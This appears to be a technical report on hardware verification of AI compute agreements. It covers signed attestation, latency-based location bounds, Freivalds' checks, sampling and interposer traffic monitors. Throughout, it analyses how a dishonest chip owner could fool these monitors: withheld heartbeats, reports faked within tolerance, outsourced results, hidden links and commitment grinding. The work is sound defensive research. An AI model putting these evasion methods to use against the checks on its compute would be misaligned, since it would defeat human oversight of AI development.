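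Memory is a partial exception. If the verifier asks for a hash of an unpredictable region of memory combined with a fresh random number, the compute die can't prepare the answer in advance. It has to keep a copy of the declared data or recreate it in time, which takes up capacity it could have used for undeclared work.

Contradictions are much harder to avoid when one of the signals comes from outside the die. An Nvidia B200 accelerator uses up to 1,200 watts, or 864 kilowatt-hours over 30 days at full power. If its signed reports show it idle for half the month but the meter reads 800 kilowatt-hours, the prover has to explain the discrepancy. But if the chip spent those two weeks training an undeclared model while reporting a declared one of similar size, the two jobs might use nearly the same power, and the meter reading would be consistent with the false report.

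Comparing accelerators' reports with one another has a similar limit. If one chip reports sending 40 terabytes to another, the second should report receiving 40 terabytes. This check is useful when the two chips come from makers who would not collude. But in a data centre full of identical chips running the same firmware, both ends of the link can report the same false number.

Signed reports also accumulate, which gives the verifier more chances to catch an error. If each false weekly report had an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance of exposing at least one in a year would be about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). The chances would probably not be independent, because a forgery that passes the checks one week is likely to pass them the next. The guarantee processor's code is open, so the prover can also test a forgery privately against the same checks before using it. The processor's privacy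 protection also keeps the verifier from seeing the underlying figures, where a person might notice something odd. Exposure is more likely to come from a source the prover did not plan for, such as an informant or an intelligence service, and the signed reports would then help prove the case against the prover.

Honest records are inconsistent too. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Restarts, failed chips and repeated work would all produce reports that don't quite match, and the treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating. The parties would therefore have to agree on a tolerance. On a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, a 5% tolerance would cover the work of 800, and a prover that kept its undeclared work within that margin would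 not need to make its false reports match perfectly.

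## What can the security die prove by itself?

The security die has its own private key, clock and memory, so its statements about these come from audited silicon. Two of the seven claims, that a registered chip is present and that it is in a stated area, need little more than this. However, the security die usually has no outside connection of its own. Its messages leave through the compute die, the host computer and a network card, all of which the prover controls.

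### Challenge and response

When the factory first powers it up, the security die generates a private key that never leaves it. The parties enter the matching public key in the treaty's registry. A check on one chip then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce because it serves only once. It signs the nonce and sends it to the chip.
2. The compute die passes the nonce to the security die, which checks the verifier's signature.
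3. The security die signs a reply containing the nonce, its serial number and a message counter.
4. The compute die passes the reply out, and the verifier checks it against the registered public key.

Although the compute die handles every message, it can't forge or alter a reply without the key. It can't collect replies in advance either, because it can't predict the nonce and the security die answers only challenges that carry the verifier's signature. Unlike the weekly report, this exchange doesn't rely on facts from the compute die, because it proves only that the security die holds its key.

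Commercial accelerators already work similarly. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a nonce as part of the attestation results, but Nvidia's key is in the closed compute die.

The secret key in a security die is much harder to copy than a serial-number label. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real equipment had gone, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The replicas could not have answered a cryptographic challenge, which requires the key.

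### What a dishonest carrier can still do

The compute die can't alter the security die's messages, but it decides whether and when to deliver them.

| Carrier's action | Remedy | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Replays an old reply | A fresh nonce in every challenge | A reply with the wrong nonce |
| Reorders messages | A counter in every signed message | Numbers out of sequence |
| Delays a reply | A deadline for each challenge | A late reply |
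| Drops a message | Heartbeats at fixed times | A gap in the schedule |

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to locate exported AI chips over mobile networks. It uses a counter inside encrypted messages to catch replays, so the chip needs neither a synchronised clock nor random numbers for this step. This is useful because Becker and colleagues showed that a random-number generator can be sabotaged, but the chip still needs good random numbers to create its keys.

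A heartbeat is a short signed message that the security die sends on a schedule, for example every hour, with the next counter value and the latest nonce. An hourly schedule lets the verifier notice a dropped message within about an hour. Without a schedule, it couldn't tell a dropped message from one the die never sent.

### When a chip goes silent

Cryptography cannot force a carrier to deliver a message, so the verifier has to decide how to interpret a missing one. The cause is often innocent, such as a power cut, a network fault or maintenance. The checking system itself can also be at fault. For example, Intel warns users of its attestation service that a nonce may expire if Nvidia's verification service responds slowly.

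Some chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year, give or take about 20 by chance. If a prover hid 1,000 chips and reported them as broken, the total would look too high, but 30 hidden chips would not stand out.

The verifier could close this gap by asking for the broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export control officials pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a place such as an embassy. A treaty could apply the same rule to chips that don't respond. The prover would have to hand over the package, working or not, and inspectors could open it to confirm that the security die is genuine.

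A rule like this makes a missing message useful evidence against a covert adversary. The prover can always drop a message, but it then has to explain the gap and perhaps produce the chip, and a state with something to hide wants to avoid both. A missing message still doesn't prove cheating, and a treaty that treated it as proof would regularly accuse honest provers.

Rajaraman and colleagues' verifier tolerates up to eight failures in a chip's last 1,000 checks and flags the chip at nine. If an honest chip fails one check in a thousand at random, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million per 1,000 checks, which take about six weeks with hourly heartbeats. But real failures would come in clusters, and a nine-hour network outage would cause the verifier to flag every chip in the building. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated outline that builds on a 2024 proposal by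 Brass and Aarne, proposes flagging a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern over hours or days.

The security die can help explain a gap in its heartbeats afterwards by storing those it couldn't deliver and sending them when the connection returns. A complete set would show that the die had power throughout and that only the connection failed. It wouldn't show where the die was in the meantime.

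Claim 1 therefore holds even if the compute die is dishonest, but it requires a short message every hour and a procedure for dealing with chips that don't respond. Even with an honest compute die, a chip in a crate has no power and can't respond, so inspectors have to count stored chips by hand. Heartbeats also provide no information about chips that were never registered.

The claim also depends on the security die staying in its package. Petrie and Aarne warn that a guarantee processor may be easier to separate from its accelerator if it was added after manufacture. A prover who did this could leave the security die answering challenges in a declared data centre and use the compute die elsewhere.

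If someone extracted the chip's key, any computer could answer location checks for the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) suggests identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which its maker would measure before sale and the verifier would measure again later. Those measurements come from the accelerator itself, so the verifier would again depend on evidence that the compute die could falsify.

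### How far away can the chip be?

The same exchange can limit the chip's distance. Suppose that a landmark, a server at a known place, sends a nonce at time t₀ and receives a valid reply at t₁. The signal has covered the distance d twice. If no signal can travel faster than v, then

t₁ − t₀ ≥ 2d / v, and so d ≤ v × (t₁ − t₀) / 2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in glass fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the verifier, or within 1,000 if the signal stayed in fibre. A state could build a chain of microwave links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier should use 1,500 kilometres.

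The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound, because the round trip also includes the time taken to route the messages and sign the reply. These delays loosen the bound but don't make it wrong. A compute die that holds a message back for 20 milliseconds adds 3,000 kilometres to the bound, but it can't reduce the bound, because the reply can't exist until the nonce has reached the security die. The compute die can therefore stop its chip from proving that the chip is nearby, but it can't make a distant chip seem close. Erich Grunewald told the newsletter Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

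One fast reply is therefore stronger evidence than any number of slow ones. *Location Verification for AI Chips* has each landmark send about 20 messages in a row and keep only the shortest reply time. The verifier could require one sufficiently fast reply from every chip each hour, and treat a chip that doesn't send one as if it had not replied at all.

Using several landmarks narrows the area. If landmarks in two cities 600 kilometres apart each receive a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres of both, in a lens-shaped area about 300 kilometres wide and 670 long. A prover that delays its replies only enlarges this area. But if a system treats each delay as an estimate of distance instead of an upper limit, a prover could shift the estimate towards the wrong place by slowing its replies to some landmarks.

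Every millisecond the security die spends on a signature also adds 150 kilometres to the bound, and a small die made on an old process might need several. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid most of this delay by encrypting the reply with a key that the chip and the verifier share, which takes about 10 microseconds and so adds 1.5 kilometres. But a verifier who holds the same key could forge replies, so the record wouldn't convince a third party. The security die could solve this by signing the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters.

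### How precise are current schemes?

*Location Verification for AI Chips* cites earlier research that located ordinary networked computers with errors of under 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. The paper converts delay into distance with a curve based on normal internet traffic, which assumes that messages take indirect routes through many routers. A private cable along a straight route would carry messages faster than the curve assumes and make a chip seem closer than it is. The paper notes that such a cable would be expensive and might attract attention, but a state could afford one. The 100-kilometre figure therefore describes accuracy on an ordinary network, and only the speed-of-light bound is reliable against a determined state.

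Rajaraman and colleagues tried to make the timing of honest replies more consistent, because a cheater can hide extra delay within the variation. They proposed putting a mobile radio and a cryptographic engine in the accelerator's package and giving each approved site its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier, so that messages would bypass the host computer. In their simulation, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds, but the verifier had to accept replies of up to 5.72 milliseconds to avoid rejecting more than one honest reply in a thousand. The difference is enough to hide a fibre link of about 260 kilometres, or about 390 kilometres of microwave links.

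The simulated verifier rejected 27% of replies that had travelled through 150 extra kilometres of fibre, 99% at 250 kilometres and all of them at 300 kilometres or more. On an ordinary 5G cell, it didn't reject every reply until the distance reached 2,000 kilometres. The ordinary cell let the chip transmit only once every 10 milliseconds, so a distant reply was often sent in the same slot as a local one. The simulation had one chip in an otherwise empty cell, and the team doesn't claim that a real cell would give the same results.

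Nvidia already offers a related service, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its data-centre accelerators. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects signed evidence from each accelerator. Nvidia says integrity checks run daily or on demand, but it supports attestation only on its two newest generations. According to The Decoder, which cites Reuters, the software infers a chip's location from how long communication with Nvidia's servers takes, about as accurately as other internet-based services. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator controls the program and can disable or remove it.

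On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which already covered more than 100,000 accelerators (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or how audits would check location (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

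US law may soon require some form of location check. In November the Senate was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would accept site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

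The cost is modest. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate the firmware work at under $1 million. Adding a security die to every package would cost far more, but the treaty would already include that expense.

Claim 2 holds, but in a weaker form than its wording suggests. A dishonest compute die can't make a distant chip appear to be inside the permitted area, but that area may be hundreds of kilometres across. This is often good enough for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has left a country. It is much less useful for a treaty that requires inspectors to distinguish a declared data centre from a secret site 20 kilometres away.

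For a tighter bound, the verifier needs a landmark at the data centre. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would put the security die within 15 kilometres, but the path through the compute die and the host would have to be fast enough to allow it. The prover might tamper with a landmark on its own premises or move it to the secret site along with the chips, so inspectors would have to seal it in place and check that it was still there. They would also need frequent challenges, because a fast reply on Monday doesn't show where the chip was on Thursday.

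### What else the die has first-hand

The security die can also attest to the time. To set its clock, it sends the verifier a nonce of its own and receives a signed time. When the reply arrives, the correct time is between the signed time and the signed time plus the wait, which the die measures itself. If the compute die delays the reply by an hour, the security die measures an hour's wait and can reject the reply. An ordinary crystal with a drift of 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day, so a daily correction is enough. Without a battery, the clock stops when the power fails, and the die has to fetch the time again before it dates anything.

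With a reliable clock, the security die can keep a dated log. If it chains the entries with hashes, as a TPM does, and puts the latest hash in each heartbeat, the prover can withhold entries but can't replace them unnoticed. The log can hold several kinds of event that the die observes directly:

- When it started up, and when it lost contact with the verifier.
- Which licences it received and when they expire. Whether the compute die stops when a licence runs out is a separate matter.
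- Which commitments the prover gave it and when.

The commitments are probably the most useful of these for supporting the other claims. Suppose the prover hands over a hash of a training record at 18:00, and the verifier chooses at 19:00 which part of the record to examine. The security die's signature shows that the prover fixed the record before it learned which part would be examined. As with distance, the compute die can cheat in only one direction, by holding the hash back so that the commitment looks later than it was. The signature doesn't show that the record describes a real training run, because the prover can also commit to an invented record.

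The die's other first-hand evidence has the same limit, because none of it concerns the compute die's work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current commercial accelerators have no trustworthy mechanism for monitoring their own use, and a security die that can only prove facts about itself doesn't provide one. A package would send the same heartbeats from the same place whether its compute die was idle, training the declared model or training a different one for a customer abroad.

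## Can a small trusted die check the arithmetic of a large untrusted one?

Claim 3 is that the declared output follows from the declared program and inputs. The security die has no first-hand record of the compute die's work, but it may not need one for this claim, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, finding the prime factors of a very long number takes enormous effort, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together, no matter who found them. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, is also easier to check than to perform.

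### Freivalds' check

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If A and B both have n rows and n columns, their product has n² entries. Each entry takes n multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2n³ operations. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a claimed product C with far less work:

1. Pick a random vector r, which is a list of n random numbers.
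2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if A(Br) equals Cr, and reject it otherwise.

If C = AB, the test always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, at about 2n² operations each, or 6n² in total. If n is 10,000, computing AB takes about 2 × 10¹² operations and the test takes about 6 × 10⁸, about 3,300 times fewer.

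A wrong C can pass the test for some choices of r. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns (20, 21) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 1), both A(Br) and Cr are (41, 93), because the two errors in the top row cancel. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) is (19, 43) and Cr is (20, 43), so the test catches the error.

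The chance of such bad luck has a simple limit. Let D = AB − C, the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column k. The test passes only if Dr is zero in every row, including row i, where

(Dr)ᵢ = Dᵢₖ × rₖ + (a sum that doesn't involve rₖ).

Once the other entries of r are fixed, only one value of rₖ makes this expression zero. If the checker draws rₖ evenly from a set of 2 values, the chance of picking that value is at most 1/2. If it draws from a million values, the chance is at most one in a million. Repeating the test with fresh vectors multiplies the chances, so 20 rounds with 2 values also get below one in a million, but they take 20 times the computation of one round. The limit holds for any error the compute die might introduce, as long as the die has no information about r when it produces its result.

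### How much data the check needs

The check saves arithmetic, but the security die still has to read all three matrices. The table shows how fast the security die would have to read to check every product as it appears. The table assumes 2 bytes per number and a compute die that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| n | Operations to multiply | Operations to check | Data to read | Reading speed |
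|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁶ | 6 MB | 3,000 GB/s |
| 4,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 9.6 × 10⁷ | 96 MB | 750 GB/s |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁸ | 600 MB | 300 GB/s |

Even a die made on an old process can manage the arithmetic. For n = 10,000, the check takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations per second, which about 300 multiply-and-add circuits could handle at 500 megahertz. Reading the matrices is much harder, requiring more than twice PCIe's data rate at n = 10,000 and as much as the H100's entire memory traffic at n = 1,000. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which timed the check on three kinds of chip, found that its running time relative to the multiplication falls in proportion to 1/n. On faster chips the matrices had to be larger before the check was worthwhile, because moving data limits the check more than arithmetic does.

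When one side of the multiplication is a single vector, checking the product with Freivalds' method takes about as much work as redoing it, as *Maverick* (2026) points out. This happens when a model generates text for one user, one word at a time. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoids the problem for models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed. Suppose the chip multiplies a vector x by the weight matrix W and claims the answer y. The checker picks a secret random vector s and calculates Ws once, in advance. It then tests each answer by checking whether y·s equals x·(Ws). If the vectors have 10,000 entries, this takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. The checker can reuse s as long as the chip never learns it, and the chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of uses.

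This method works for a finished model, but training changes the weights at every step, so the checker would have to recalculate Ws each time. Even with fixed weights, the checker has to read x and y, which at n = 10,000 and full speed amounts to 200 gigabytes per second. A security die with an ordinary connection could therefore check only a sample of the products.

### What rounding does to the guarantee

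The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so the order of additions can change the answer. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A(Br) and Cr add the same quantities in different orders, so they rarely match exactly, even when the chip has done the multiplication properly.

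The checker needs a tolerance because even correct products leave a mismatch. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured this mismatch on two workstation cards from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and used it to set a tolerance of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ of the result for 16-bit arithmetic. A correct product had a mismatch of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ and passed. After they flipped one bit in it, the mismatch rose to 2.0 × 10⁻³ and the check rejected it. The check also flagged a product calculated in 8-bit arithmetic.

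If the check allows a tolerance, passing it shows only that C is close to AB, and a dishonest compute die can exploit the difference. It could compute as imprecisely as the tolerance allows and use the time saved for other work, or hide a message in the last digits of its results. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), like Alpay and Başaran, sets the tolerance from honest runs on the hardware in question, so a dishonest die could loosen it by deliberately computing less precisely during those runs. To prevent this, the parties would have to derive the tolerance from the mathematics of rounding or from calculations on hardware that the verifier trusts.

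Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem. Tramèr and Boneh converted their models to integers and calculated modulo a prime number, which restored the exact guarantee and reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. They expected this to be harder in training, where weights vary much more in size.

### Two designs that pair a trusted chip with a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) studies almost the same pairing as an AI package with a security die. A government or company wants a fast chip but can get one only from a foreign factory it doesn't trust. In the paper's system, Zebra, the untrusted chip does the computation and produces a proof that it did so correctly. A second chip, made on an old process in a trusted factory, checks the proof.

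Zebra treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends random challenges about the last layer, and the untrusted chip's responses reduce the claim about that layer to a claim about the layer before it. The chips repeat this until the claim is only about the inputs, which the trusted chip already has. For a computation 20 layers deep with 16,384 operations per layer, the probability that the trusted chip accepts a wrong result is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

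The team designed and simulated the circuits but didn't manufacture the chips. In their model, the trusted chip used a 350-nanometre process and the untrusted one a 7-nanometre process. Zebra beat running everything on a trusted chip, by about two to three times, only when the two processes were more than a decade apart and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it was orders of magnitude less efficient than running the computation on the fast chip without proof, because producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself.

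Zebra also depends on random data that a trusted party prepares in advance. The team suggests delivering the data on encrypted hard drives, and a 10-terabyte drive would last a day at 10,000 runs per second. Rival states would have to agree on who prepares the drives. The design also assumes that the chip's owner is honest and will keep the untrusted chip isolated from everything except the checker, but under a treaty the owner is the one suspected of cheating.

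Slalom is closer to what a treaty needs because it checks the results of ordinary matrix multiplication and doesn't require a proof from the fast chip. Tramèr and Boneh used an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, as the trusted part and an Nvidia graphics card as the untrusted one. The enclave sends each matrix multiplication to the card, checks the answer with Freivalds' method and performs the remaining steps itself. On several image-recognition networks, this was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. For a 50-layer network, the chance that the enclave would accept a wrong answer from the card was less than one in 22 billion.

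The check still slowed the card down. An unchecked card was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave alone, so it was at least 2.5 times as fast as Slalom at its best. Processing a single image in one network required more than 50 megabytes of traffic between the enclave and the card. The steps that stayed in the enclave took about 1.5% of that network's computing time. The same share of a modern accelerator's work would be 15 trillion operations per second, too much for a small die on an old process. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem.

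### Declaring the job and checking a sample

Checking the product alone proves little, because the compute die could supply a correct product of two irrelevant matrices. The verifier must also check that A contains the declared weights and that B came from the previous step. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a compute graph, which lists every operation in the job with its inputs and outputs. The developer could declare the whole graph in advance, which suits jobs with a fixed sequence of operations, or declare each operation as it runs. In some models, the input text determines which parts of the network run, so developers can't list every operation in advance.

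Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten operations per second, each needing a kilobyte of description. For 100,000 accelerators working on one model, the descriptions would total a gigabyte per second, so each security die would store only its own part or a summary. Petrie and Aarne also warn that hidden state inside the accelerator could affect a result and make it hard to check against the declared graph.

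With a graph in place, a check of one product could run as follows:

1. The compute die multiplies A by B and sends the security die hashes of A, B and C.
2. The security die records the hashes and the time.
3. It decides at random whether to examine this product.
4. If so, the compute die sends the matrices. The security die confirms that they match the hashes, and that the hashes of A and B match the declared weights and the previous step's output.
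5. It runs Freivalds' check and adds the result to its signed log.

The commitment in step 1 must come before the random choice in step 3. If the compute die could predict which products the security die would check, it could compute only those correctly. It must also be unable to predict r. In the two-by-two example, if the compute die could predict that r = (1, 1), it could add any number to one entry, subtract it from the entry beside it, and still pass. Alpay and Başaran showed that an attacker who knew the random vectors could pass with an error half the size of the correct result. The design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) fixes the claimed product before drawing the random vectors, and lets later steps read only that fixed copy so that the system can't check one product and use another.

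Checking everything isn't necessary. If a share p of the products is wrong, and the security die checks n products at random, the chance of catching at least one wrong product is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 1% of the products are wrong, 300 random checks will catch at least one with a probability of about 95%, the same as for inspectors sampling finished dies, but these checks are quick. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, checking 300 products means reading 180 gigabytes, which takes three minutes at a gigabyte per second. The number of checks needed depends on p and hardly at all on the size of the job, so 300 checks work as well for a billion products as for a million. To catch an error rate of 0.1% with the same probability, the die needs about 3,000 checks.

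Sampling works well against a prover that cheats to save computing time, because it must fake about 1% of the work to free 1% of the chip. The prover could concentrate its cheating on a few very large products, so the security die should make each product's chance of being checked proportional to the number of operations it takes. Sampling works badly against sabotage, where one wrong product in a million may be enough and 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding it.

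Petrie and Aarne also propose a simpler check, in which the guarantee processor redoes part of the work. A Blackwell chip has 192 processor blocks called streaming multiprocessors, so rechecking one block's work takes roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power. For a product with n = 10,000, the security die could recalculate a square piece of C containing 1/192 of its entries. This takes about 10¹⁰ operations, 17 times as many as Freivalds' check, but needs only about 30 megabytes of data instead of 600. It would expose a compute die that had skipped the whole product, but it would miss a single altered entry 191 times out of 192. Unlike Freivalds' check, the method also works for operations other than matrix multiplication.

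Either way, the compute die has to be able to reveal part of a matrix without sending all of it. It can hash the matrix in small pieces, then hash the hashes together in pairs until only one is left, and send that one as its commitment. To reveal one piece out of a million, it sends that piece and 20 hashes totaling about 640 bytes. If hashing takes about 75 operations per byte, which is Petrie and Aarne's rough figure for encryption, hashing three matrices of this size adds about 2% to the operations needed for the multiplication.

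A failed check can have an innocent cause. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand returned wrong results without reporting an error. The parties would therefore need a procedure for repeating the check and inspecting the chip.

### Rerunning the work or proving it

A verifier could also do without the security die and rerun part of the job on its own accelerators. Rounding is less of a problem if the chips match. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model gave results identical to the last bit for operations that always add in the same order. Some other operations varied slightly between runs, even on one card, so the verifier would have to ban them or set a tolerance for them. It would also need chips that it trusts and access to weights that the prover wants to keep secret.

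A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would in principle avoid both needs. A prover could show that a declared model produced a declared output without disclosing the weights, and the verifier could check the proof on any computer. For large models, however, producing the proof still takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

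Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduced this work by sampling. Their system divides a run of the model into chunks, commits to the data passing between them, and proves only some of the chunks. In September 2026 they reported a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, divided into 163 chunks. The system proved the first and last chunks, as it always does, and three others chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds (about 21 minutes) on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and the verifier checked it in 46 seconds without the weights. If the other chunks took as long, a full proof would take about eleven hours.

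Checking three random chunks out of 161 gives a 1.9% chance of catching one particular false chunk, so it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach 95%. The system also isn't zero-knowledge yet, since the proofs may leak information about the weights. It proves the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model, which in tests on a smaller model, TinyLlama, chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time.

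Lim and Yong also measured how quickly a prover can cheat when its own commitments determine which chunks it has to prove. The prover can fake a chunk, see whether the sample includes it, and if so change the commitments slightly and try again. On GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if a sample had a 95% chance of including the fake, the prover would need only about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second. They conclude that the random choice has to come from outside the prover, after the system has accepted exactly one set of commitments for the job. A security die could do this by drawing the random numbers itself and refusing a second set of commitments.

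Proofs of this kind are harder for training. The computation they require depends mostly on the number of weights. The prover can commit to a finished model's weights once and reuse that commitment, but in training it would have to commit to new weights at every step. For now, checking inside the package takes much less computation and gives similar privacy, but unlike a mathematical proof, it requires the parties to trust the security die.

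### Where did the result come from?

All these methods test whether a stated result is correct, not where or when it was calculated. A prover could run the declared job on unregistered accelerators in another building and send the results to a registered package. The compute die could then pass them to the security die while training a secret model. Every check would pass because every result is correct. The checks would also pass if the compute die returned answers it had stored from an identical job last month. Lim and Yong say that even proving every chunk would not show how much physical computation took place.

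Claim 3 holds even if the compute die is dishonest, provided that the prover declares the job in detail, commitments come before random choices, and the parties agree on a tolerance or use whole-number arithmetic. The compute die can even deliver the data, because the check fails if the die alters anything after committing to it. How the security die could see the data without the compute die's help matters more for the other claims.

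For a finished model, a security die could check samples of the arithmetic with little computing power and a modest connection, although the compute die might use about 2% of its computing power on hashes. Checking training is less certain. The mathematics also applies to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, but nobody appears to have demonstrated such checks on a large training run with an untrusted accelerator.

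## What is gained if all data must pass through audited silicon?

Checks on arithmetic work even if the compute die delivers the data, but they don't show where else the die sends it, so they can't establish claim 4, that the chip exchanged data only with declared chips. A treaty might allow any number of clusters with up to 1,000 accelerators each. A prover with sixteen full clusters could connect them with undeclared cables and train one large model on all 16,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, so checking any one chip's arithmetic wouldn't reveal the connection.

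The compute die's own list of the devices it exchanges data with is unreliable, because the die could leave one out. But it can't exchange data without a physical connection. If every connection ends in audited silicon, that silicon can record the traffic itself, and the compute die's list is no longer needed. This arrangement meets, for data, Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the check. A security die that sits beside the compute die doesn't meet it, because it receives only the messages that the compute die sends it.

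Routing data through audited silicon achieves very little if even one connection bypasses it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so a full set of updates to them takes up about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. A single NVLink connection that bypassed the audited silicon could carry that in a second or two.

### Counting the ports

The table lists the connections of an accelerator like the H100, with Petrie and Aarne's speeds for the three fastest.

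| Connection | What is at the other end | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory interface | HBM stacks in the same package | 3,000 GB/s |
| NVLink | Other accelerators, often through switches | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe | Host computer, network card, storage drives | 128 GB/s |
| Management wires | A controller that monitors temperature and power | Slow |
| Test and debugging pins | Factory test equipment, normally nothing | Slow |
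| Power supply | Voltage regulators | Carries no data by design |

The number of data paths grows quickly outside the package. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell accelerators in 18 trays. Petrie and Aarne describe each tray as having four accelerators, two ordinary processors, four network cards for traffic between racks and eight slots for storage drives, which makes 72 of these network cards and 144 drive slots per rack. The rack also has nine NVLink switches, a separate network for the internet and storage, and another for management. A prover could put a small radio or a second network card in an empty drive slot.

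New products may add more connections. HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity* discusses images of an upcoming AMD accelerator that appear to show ordinary memory chips beside the HBM stacks. The article leaves open which chip the extra memory connects to. A monitor that covered only the HBM would miss data moving to and from this extra memory.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that no hidden wire bypasses the audited part. Siemens' *Verifying your 2.5/3D IC device assembly level netlist* (2026) reports that packages with many dies and HBM often have more than a million pins, and that the usual ways of checking their connections take a lot of work and aren't exhaustive. Siemens sells software that checks every connection between the dies mathematically. This would help the parties review a package's design files, but they would still have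 to check that finished packages match them. The files also can't show what a closed compute die does with its pins. A pin labelled as a spare could carry data if the designers had secretly connected a transmitter to it.

### Monitors in the interposer

An active interposer is a natural place for the audited silicon because the other dies sit on top of it and use its wiring. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) described such a design in an earlier paper, also called *2.5D Root of Trust*. They assumed that the dies on top contained trojans and ran hostile code.

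They also considered putting the security functions in one or more separate chiplets on a passive interposer, a design close to the one in the treaty proposals. They rejected it because those chiplets would be a bottleneck for all traffic between the dies, and because the parties would need trusted factories for both the chiplets and the interposer. An older proposal stacked a monitor on top of an ordinary processor, but the monitor relied on special circuits inside the processor to deliver the signals it monitored, so a tampered processor could have withheld them.

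Their design has 64 small processor cores that share several memory chips. A transaction monitor in the interposer guards each memory chip, and handles a request as follows:

1. A core asks to read or write at some address. The interposer's port adds the core's identity number to the request. The core can't choose this number, so it can't pose as another core.
2. The monitor compares the core's number, the address and the type of access with a list of rules.
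3. If the request is a write, the monitor also checks whether the rules forbid this core from writing that particular value there. This can stop a program from copying a secret key into shared memory.
4. If no rule allows the request, the monitor drops it, returns a generic error and alerts a management processor inside the interposer.

The address check takes the same time whether the monitor allows a request or refuses it, so a hostile core can't use the delay to find out which areas the rules protect. In one test, the cores jointly calculated a Fourier transform, a common operation in signal processing. Core 2 tried to overwrite core 1's stored result, and the monitor blocked the write.

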